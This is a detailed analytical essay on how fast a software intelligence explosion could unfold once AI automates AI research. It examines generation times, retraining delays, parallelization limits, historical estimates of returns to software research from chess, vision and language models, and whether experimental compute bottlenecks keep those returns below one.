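The theorem shows the problem with the infinity in the formula for the window. The formula uses doubling times, which can shrink toward zero while generation time stays the same, because each generation can contain more and more doublings. It assumes that every doubling feeds back into research immediately, even when a doubling takes only 16 hours.

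Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some feedback loops, such as an agent rewriting the tools around it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. He therefore expects that an explosion might speed up while generation times fall, settle into very fast exponential growth once they stop falling, and level off as the AI nears some limit.

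This removes the vertical asymptote but still allows fast progress to a finite goal. A steady tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress each year. Ord also points out that measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on f at every level. Only returns up to the goal affect the window, so such measurements are more useful for estimating it than for predicting a singularity.

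### How a minimum generation time puts a floor under the window

Suppose a new AI system can take over the research only every month and a half. Within each round, the current system does all the work, so research labour stays constant while improvements keep getting harder to find. Suppose also that p is 0.3, the initial speed-up is eight, and the effective limit is infinitely far away.

If r is unlimited, improvements never get harder to find. The first round produces four doublings, at 0.375 months each. The new system then makes progress 2^(0.3 × 4), or about 2.3, times as fast, so the second round produces about nine more. The third easily completes the million-fold gain. The whole process takes three rounds, or 4.5 months, compared with two months if every improvement fed back immediately.

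| r | Improvements feed back at once | New system every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 9 months |
| 2.0 | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 4.5 months |
| Unlimited | 2.0 months | 4.5 months |

Here, raising r beyond 3.6 doesn't shorten the window further, because the window can't contain fewer than three rounds. A larger initial speed-up reduces the minimum window, but by less than it would with immediate feedback. With a speed-up of 32 and unlimited r, the window would be about two weeks if improvements fed back immediately, but it is three months when they feed back in rounds. No combination of values can make the window shorter than one round.

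The example probably overstates the delay. Changes that let an existing system run on less compute, or give it better tools, can take effect within days. Davidson and Houlden also say that their initial speed-up already allows for the time needed to train new systems, so adding a minimum generation time may count some of that time twice.

### Retraining from scratch

The minimum length of a generation depends largely on training time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that training a leading system takes about three months. He argues that progress can still accelerate, because a company can use some of its software gains to shorten training instead of making the next system more capable. If training becomes twice as efficient, an equally capable system needs half the computation, and so about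 half the time.

His central assumption is that software must double about five times for the pace of research to double. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the whole cycle needs six doublings to become twice as fast, and acceleration is about 20% slower. The slowdown is greater in extreme cases, because if one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace of research, the company now needs two.

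Davidson and Houlden account for this in a variant of their model by replacing the acceleration exponent ε with ε/(1 + |ε|). The new exponent has the same sign as ε, so the threshold stays at r = 1. With p at 0.3 and no effective limit, the window grows from 3.3 to 3.6 months when r is 2.0, and from 2.0 to 2.4 months when r is unlimited.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, retraining makes almost no difference. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and for at least ten years of progress it is 19% and 17%. The retraining variant can raise the chances despite the extra delay because it also softens slowdowns, on the assumption that a company can do longer training runs when progress is slow. With r at 0.6, for example, it shortens the window from 38 months to 28. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to trust one significant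 figure at most, so gaps of one or two percentage points mean little.

However, the variant has no minimum training time. It assumes that training runs can become half as long whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that they are already short enough when the window begins. Forethought also tried a model in which automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. In that model, better methods help only slowly at first, because most of what the system has learned still comes from the original run. The table gives the time until software reaches infinity in this model.

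| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining more than triples the length of the explosion in every row, or roughly doubles it if the original run takes 30 days instead. Davidson concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies had shortened their training runs beforehand or could gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining.

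The delay depends on how suddenly AI automates research. If AI takes over gradually, companies will have reasons to shorten training as it does, and the small effect in the simulations is plausible. If full automation arrives suddenly, training the first new generation could take months, which would give people time at the very start of the window.

### Limits on parallel research

Another weakness of the equation is that it implies doubling research labour raises the pace by the same percentage no matter how many researchers there already are. This matters in an explosion because a million-fold gain in software would turn the initial 900-fold increase in labour into the equivalent of a 900-million-fold one.

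Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, too, many computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also need to combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work.

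He therefore adds to his model what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software that divides a project among AI agents. The amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or parallelization technology. If this technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth continue to accelerate.

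As an extreme example, suppose that r is 1.2 and research can use no more than about 1,000 times the labour available at the start. The first ten doublings take 3.2 months, as they would without the limit. After that, extra labour adds nothing while improvements keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The million-fold gain then takes 9.8 months instead of 5.5. With r at 3.6, improvements get harder to find more slowly, so the same limit lengthens the window only from 2.6 to 3.2 months.

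In Trammell's model, historical estimates of r can rule out an explosion but can't show that one will happen. Software feedback still fails to accelerate if r is below one, but when r is above one, the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held progress back before the limits on working in parallel did, so past human research may provide little evidence about that rate.

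Tadepalli models a related limit that applies before automation is complete. He assumes that AI can do only some research tasks and that progress on one task is a poor substitute for progress on another. Under his equation, if AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies raises research effort only about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90% of them, the maximum increase is about 370-fold. Cheaper copies can therefore add much more to research effort once AI can do nearly all the tasks.

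AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training, which could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, or more varied in how they think, and so make progress that extra copies of the same system could not. That makes it harder to express greater skill as a number of extra copies, as S does. Once further copies add almost nothing, even a modest gain in skill may achieve more than any number of them.

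## Historical estimates of the returns to software research

We can calculate the window for any value of r, but we have to estimate r from evidence, nearly all of which is the record of human researchers improving software. Central estimates for individual fields run from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of the uncertainty ranges around them include 1.

### Two methods

The quick method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research. Call the efficiency of the software A and the amount of research under way I. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is

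θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

where θ is a constant. If A grows at a steady rate, this expression has to stay the same, so I^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of I times λ then equals the growth rate of A times β, which gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of I)

If efficiency grows by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, their ratio gives an r of 1.5. That estimate is right for the feedback loop only if the growth in researchers drove all of the progress. Computing power for experiments usually grew too, which tends to make the estimate too high.

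Dividing the rate of software progress by the growth rate of the number of researchers gives a reliable estimate of r only if growth is steady, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a team of constant size improves its software over a year, the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. In less extreme cases, the ratio is still too high because it includes progress that the existing researchers would have made without new colleagues. The error shrinks if steady growth continues, but that can take many years.

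The slower method fits the whole equation to the record. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several versions of this method and applied them to real data. They add random variation to the equation, so that progress can come in spurts, and look for the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most probable. This takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, and far more for a precise answer. For fields with less data, they start from a prior, a spread of values that seem plausible before looking at the record, and use Bayes' rule to narrow it based on the record.

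### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points on its playing strength, from 2013 onwards. They converted gains in strength into gains in efficiency by asking how much extra computing time an older version would have needed to match them. They counted about 99 points of Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, as one doubling of efficiency. For research input, they used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where contributors check whether a proposed change makes the program stronger.

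Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing grew by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio therefore overstates r almost threefold, and in the loop it would imply accelerating progress where the fitted value implies slowing progress.

Part of the reason is that Stockfish was young. The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research so far, and a young project's total doubles quickly. If daily testing grows by 23% a year, it doubles about three times in the ten years after the project's first year. The total number of tests ever run doubles more than five times in that period, because it starts so small. The simple ratio divides by the smaller number of doublings, so it overstates the returns.

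The fitted equation, where λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, also shows the problem. At those values, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, and Stockfish's growth would take well over a decade to slow to near that rate. Most of the 55% was temporary, because easy improvements were still available. Efficiency also jumped suddenly in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, and the ratio includes that jump as if it were ordinary growth.

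The chess estimate of r is only about 1.2 standard errors below one, so the data don't rule out acceleration. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the result as weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess programs.

The chess data at least suggest that research effort mattered. Erdil and colleagues could reject the possibility that it had no effect on Stockfish's progress (p = 0.004). They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on US productivity (p = 0.13), although their estimate of r for the US, about 0.25, was close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found. They also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the chess record and tried to predict the rest. The version in which testing matters gave the later results about 16 times the probability of the version in which it doesn't. However,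 contributors may run more tests when they expect big gains, in which case part of the relationship comes from expected gains leading to more testing.

The Stockfish estimate also measures research input in tests, which is a poor match for the feedback loop. Tests use computing power, whereas the loop adds research labour and holds computing power fixed. If the number of contributors had doubled while the testing machines stayed the same, Stockfish might have improved much less than an r of 0.83 implies.

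### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also studied four fields for which they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Two of these, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are parts of AI. The others are SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

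| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Simple ratio | Median r after fitting | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The prior for r was deliberately vague, with a median of one and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrows that range greatly, to a factor of about three for computer vision. This assumes the equation is right, which a single growth rate can't test. All four medians lie between the simple ratio and the prior's median, so the prior probably still influences them somewhat.

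Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above one, and the growth rate behind it is mostly an assumption. Erdil and colleagues based it on the abstract of a paper which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Hardware efficiency had doubled about every two years, so they assumed that software efficiency had too. They add that progress was much faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

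Epoch AI's summary says that the medians above one are not statistically significant in any of the four fields, which seems to conflict with the SAT interval. Epoch gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are better. That seems reasonable if the aim is a reliable estimate, but the fields with worse data are closer to AI research.

### Language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, but counted papers instead of authors.

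| Field | 90% interval for r | Includes one? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | Yes |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | No |

The central estimates of the returns to software research run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The evidence for acceleration therefore looks strongest in the field closest to the systems that might automate AI research.

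Taken at face value, with p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, the interval for language models gives a window of 2.7 to 6.6 months, and the interval for reinforcement learning gives one of 2.8 months to 68 years. The short ends are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the windows comes from how far below one r might be.

I would not put much weight on the interval for language models excluding one, because the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about the rate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate, roughly threefold a year, and assumed it had stayed constant. If software actually improved 1.5-fold a year, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.7.

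These fits also provide little information about λ and β separately. When research and efficiency both grow steadily, many pairs of exponents with the same ratio fit the record equally well. In the US productivity data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are only about as useful as three for separating the exponents. Their median λ for computer vision is 1.41, with an interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above one unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. Even a perfect historical estimate of r would therefore leave both p and the pace of an explosion uncertain.

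### How fast software improves

The largest uncertainty is the rate of software progress. For language models, researchers usually measure it by the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho gathered the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated threefold progress a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data, and a 2025 paper by Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated threefold. Another 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method, and Aaron Scher's median estimate was 16. Ho's best guess is now ten times a year, including gains made after the main training run, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

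To calculate r from such a rate, we also need to know how fast the amount of research grew. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's staff counts that its workforce grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year between 2022 and 2025. Elsewhere in the article, they say AI companies almost double their staff each year.

| Software progress per year | Source of the rate | r if staff grow 2.3 times a year | r if staff double each year |
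|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Low end of the interval in the 2024 paper | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | Central estimate in the 2024 paper | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

If staff grows 2.3-fold a year, r exceeds one when software improves more than 2.3-fold a year. Nearly all of Ho's ranges include 2.3-fold. By the simple ratio, r would only about double, not rise several-fold as Ho suggests, if software improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, because a tenfold gain contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one.

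The rate of software progress affects the window through both r and the time a doubling takes before automation. If p is 0.3 and threefold progress a year goes with a first doubling of 0.375 months, r is 1.3 and the window is 4.9 months. Raising the rate to ten times a year lifts r to 2.8, which shortens the window to 2.8 months. It also halves the first doubling, which brings the window down to about 1.3 months. Lowering the rate to 1.5 times a year lengthens the window to ten years through r alone, and to 27 years when the longer first doubling is included. Davidson and Houlden vary r in their simulations but hold the recent doubling time at three months, so they leave out this second effect.

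The estimates are so imprecise because companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their models, and because tests of ability become too easy within a few years. Some analysts pick a level of ability and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. This method can be badly wrong when there are only a few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in training efficiency.

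Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires more assumptions. In one paper, Ho assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating. Epoch AI also points out that companies can tune their models to do well on standard tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

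Still, several imperfect methods suggest that software becomes at least a few times more efficient each year, and a simple comparison supports them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of other GPT models, Ho estimates that this improvement corresponds to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain each year. Even that narrow range gives an r from 0.8 to 1.9 if staff grow by a factor of 2.3 a year.

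### Who counts as a researcher

The number of papers is a weak measure of research on language models, since many people who train them publish nothing. A count of language papers also leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas language models use. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature taken largely from computer vision. Counting a company's staff includes employees who don't publish, but it leaves out people elsewhere, such as the academics whose work OpenAI uses.

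Including academic researchers would probably raise the estimate of r, the returns to software research. Academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so with the wider count, the same progress comes from slower growth in total research. But outside ideas may each contribute less, since academics often can't test them at the scale of the largest models.

How a field is defined affects these estimates most when the field is new. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers also involved deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Their figures imply that this group grew by about 90% a year. Many of these authors may have moved from older kinds of vision research, in which case part of the growth did not come from new vision researchers. If a broader count of vision researchers had grown half as fast, the simple ratio would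 have been 2.9 instead of 1.45.

Economists face the same difficulty outside software. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but could not decide whose research to count, because the fall depended on electric generators as well as on fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In principle, researchers could choose a measure of research by testing which one predicts progress best, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure does significantly better than assuming that research has no effect.

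Headcount also leaves out whatever else companies buy. Ho suspects that much of the recent progress in software comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. Epoch AI reports that one data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. If spending on data has grown faster than staff, counting only staff attributes to them progress that the companies paid other people to produce, which makes the estimate of r too high.

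### What counts as better software

The feedback loop depends on how much research work a chip can do, so the most relevant measure is the compute needed to run an AI system. The historical estimates mostly measure something else. The computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither exactly matches the model.

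More efficient training contributes to the feedback loop mainly by producing more capable systems, so estimating its effect again requires converting skill into an equivalent number of extra copies. Ho and Whitfill note that their equation holds for training efficiency only if doubling the training compute is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. The historical figure understates r if the doubling has a larger effect than that, and overstates r if it has a smaller one.

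Some savings in training compute also aren't available at the frontier. In distillation, a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, which makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency. But the larger model has to be trained first, so distillation can't produce a system beyond the best existing one. In an explosion, each new system has to go beyond the last, so this kind of progress would help much less than the historical rate implies. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs, so growth in compute can look like better software.

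Improvements made after the main training run have the opposite effect. Most estimates for language models capture them poorly or leave them out, since companies publish little about how much compute they use at that stage. Epoch AI cites estimates of a 5- to 30-fold saving in compute for typical individual improvements of this kind, and of about tenfold for the first models that reason before answering, on difficult science and maths tests. But r depends on how fast such gains accumulate, which the size of a single improvement doesn't show.

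### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for many of these problems. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data on the question (Epoch AI prefers chess), and adjust it five times. In the last column of the table, I calculate what their final estimate would be if they left out one adjustment and kept the others, treating the final deduction as a 30% cut.

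| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis for its size | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity | 0.6 |
| Software also improves after the main training run | 4 | Judgement | 0.8 |
| Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 | Judgement | 1.6 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times | 2.1 |
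| Returns worsen before automation arrives | 1.2 | A guess about the effective limit | 1.7 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Without either of the upward adjustments, r would be below one, and without any of the downward ones, it would be at least 1.6.

Davidson and Houlden double the estimate to adjust for capability. They assume that training a model with twice the effective compute is worth two doublings of the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

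They multiply r by 1.45 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They cut the doubling time of training efficiency by the same factor for the same reason, but they don't derive the factor from data. Anthropic's rough estimate is that these improvements add a threefold gain each year. Combined with threefold progress in the main run, that would double r instead of raising it by 45%, and the final figure would be about 1.65. Anthropic gives no reasoning for its estimate, so it's hard to call it better evidence than the 1.45 multiplier.

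The cut from 4 to 3, also a judgement, accounts for experimental compute no longer growing. The next cut accounts for another effect of fixed hardware. In the past, each increase in hardware scale let researchers look for methods that work only at that scale, where the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. With fixed hardware, this supply of easy discoveries ends. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of accuracy, found that it doubled every 16 months. They therefore multiply r by 9/16, which attributes the whole difference to hardware scale, although the studies also used different methods.

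The last adjustment accounts for the possibility that returns to software research will fall as the field matures, since returns are lower in most other fields. Davidson and Houlden apply their straight-line decline, with the effective limit about ten orders of magnitude away, so r starts at 1.7 and falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude. They expect three orders of magnitude by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5. If full automation came in 2028 instead, r would fall only to about 1.4.

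This step also has a small inconsistency. The estimated distance to the limit is for software at the moment of full automation, but the deduction applies it to today's software. If about 11 orders of magnitude remain at full automation, about 14 remain now. With that correction, the deduction falls to under 0.4 and r is about 1.3.

They then put r between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. This distribution implies a 58% chance that r is above one. The width of the range is also a choice, since applying the same adjustments to the 90% interval for computer vision would give only about 0.7 to 2.1. The wider range allows for errors in the adjustments and in the choice of field.

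That percentage is sensitive to the choice of multiplier. Davidson and Houlden say they put more weight on the machine-learning experiments than on the studies of human productivity, yet their multiplier of 2 is close to the midpoint of the two sets of estimates. If they had used the experiments' figure of 1.7, r would have been 1.02 and the chance of acceleration 51%. The window at the central value would have changed much less, from 5.5 months to 7.2.

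## Evidence on whether experimental compute holds returns below one

The historical estimates of r mostly attribute software progress to researchers, but those researchers also had more chips for their experiments every year. If the hardware were fixed, any progress that came from adding chips would stop.

Suppose a company's staff and experimental compute both double every year, while its software doubles 1.6 times a year. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.6. But if labour accounts for half of research input (an α of 0.5), the extra staff produced half of that progress and the extra chips produced the other half. If the number of chips stayed fixed, each doubling of labour would yield 0.8 doublings of software. With p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, lowering r from 1.6 to 0.8 lengthens the window from 3.9 months to 13.

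Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3, although their median α is 0.5. A cut of a quarter is consistent with that α only if the number of researchers doubled three times for each doubling of experimental compute. Halving r instead would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.8.

Lately, compute has probably grown faster than staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold. If experimental compute grew as fast as the stock of chips, the simple ratio gives these values of r on fixed hardware:

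| Labour's share of research input | r if software improves threefold a year | r if software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| One-third | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If labour's share is a half, software has to improve about 7.6-fold a year for r to exceed one, compared with 2.3-fold if labour is the only input. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is above the higher threshold, but much of his range is below it.

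Spending gives a rough idea of labour's share, because a company that keeps its costs down will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That cost presumably includes final training runs, so labour's share of research alone may be higher.

### How easily researchers can replace experiments

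The table assumes that labour's share stays the same as the amount of labour changes. Whether this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher.

In the test kitchen, the elasticity is zero if every trial loaf needs one cook and one oven. Hiring more cooks without buying ovens then adds no trials. The elasticity is infinite if cooks can work out how a loaf would turn out without baking it, so that ten cooks can always replace one oven. Each extra cook would then add as much as the first, however few ovens there were.

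The usual formula for the cases in between is

R = (α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L and C are labour and experimental compute relative to their levels just before automation. As σ approaches one, this becomes the L^α · C^(1−α) of Davidson and Houlden's model.

If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. With C fixed at one, research input cannot exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ), however large L becomes. Labour's share falls towards zero, so p and r do too. If σ is above one, labour's share rises towards one, and r approaches λ/β, the ratio that the historical studies try to estimate.

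Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above one, λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly one, λα must exceed β. If σ is below one, β must be negative, which is also the condition for a fixed team of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that better algorithms will achieve little without more compute and data. Tom Davidson's reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025), quotes them as saying that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. They instead used an estimate from US manufacturing, which puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7.

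If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7 and labour's share starts at a half, more labour can raise research input at most fivefold. With λ at 0.6, unlimited labour could then raise the pace of progress only 2.6-fold. The formula is symmetrical, so the same limit applies to a company with today's staff and unlimited compute. A 2.6-fold limit on the gain from compute seems low, given how much researchers could do if they could test every idea at full size. Manufacturing is also a weak guide to the effects of a sudden 900-fold increase in workforce, since no factory has had one.

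### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Only DeepMind's record covers the whole period, and DeepSeek's covers just two years.

In their first version, research needs compute regardless of the size of the experiments. They ask how much research compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and estimate an elasticity of 2.58. In their second version, research needs experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. They therefore divide research compute by training compute, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity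 is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions give opposite answers because the price falls relative to wages in one and rises in the other. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they were treating it as a substitute for researchers. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

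| Observations used | σ, compute as such | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with a different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second version has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, their equation can be rearranged to remove research compute. It then tests only whether headcount moved with relative wages, after allowing for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

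Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of experimental to training compute, one to three, is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it were off by the same factor every year, but there's no evidence that it was.

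The first version has better data, but wages and compute prices both mostly followed steady trends, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. Companies may also have bought more compute because investors gave them more money or because larger models worked better, rather than because compute got cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

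### When better software also makes experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as "qualitatively similar" to the main results, but the estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below one, while the main estimate it checks is above one. This check accounts for software that gets more out of each chip, and assumes that this efficiency doubles every eight months. Under that assumption, the price of compute fell by more than the rental price of chips did, so companies responded less strongly to each fall in price. The estimate is only about one standard error below one.

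Research input has no ceiling in this version, although an elasticity below one would normally cap it. If better software halves the compute needed both to run an experiment and to run an AI researcher, the same chips support twice as many of each. Research input then doubles whatever the elasticity is, and r stays at λ/β, so the feedback loop can accelerate even when a company is short of chips.

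More efficient methods don't ease the limit on experimental compute if useful experiments must be close to the size of the frontier system. Chan and colleagues point out that these methods reduce the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion. If a company uses the savings to train a more ambitious system, testing ideas for that system takes as much compute as before, so the same chips can't run any more frontier-sized experiments.

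The company could instead keep its frontier system at the same level and use the savings for research. It would then have more experiments and more AI researchers, but the researchers would be no smarter. The million-fold gain in S could take this form because S measures research work, not capability. People worried about superintelligent systems would find such a gain less alarming.

### What small experiments miss

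The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that they can. They trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade, and measured how much more compute the older methods needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and together, all the ones they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

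They traced most of the missing progress to improvements whose value grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending the trend to the compute that notable models typically used by 2023 gives a 352-fold gain, not counting later refinements to the transformer.

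A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct.

That reconstruction extrapolates a long way, because none of their models had more than 29 million parameters. The two changes would still account for most of the progress if the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers were off by a quarter in either direction. Improvements in training data, which they didn't test, may explain some of the remaining gap to 22,000-fold.

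If gains from algorithms depend on scale, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from applying old discoveries in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and had grown severalfold by 2023. This growth came from larger training runs rather than a new discovery, so it would stop if hardware were fixed.

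For very small training runs, they estimate total progress at only about 20-fold. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 for the 3,360-fold gain at 2023 scale. If the same research effort had produced only 4.3 doublings, r would have been 37% as large. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, or 56%, to allow for the end of growth in hardware scale. Multiplying by 37% instead would lower their final r from 1.2 to about 0.8.

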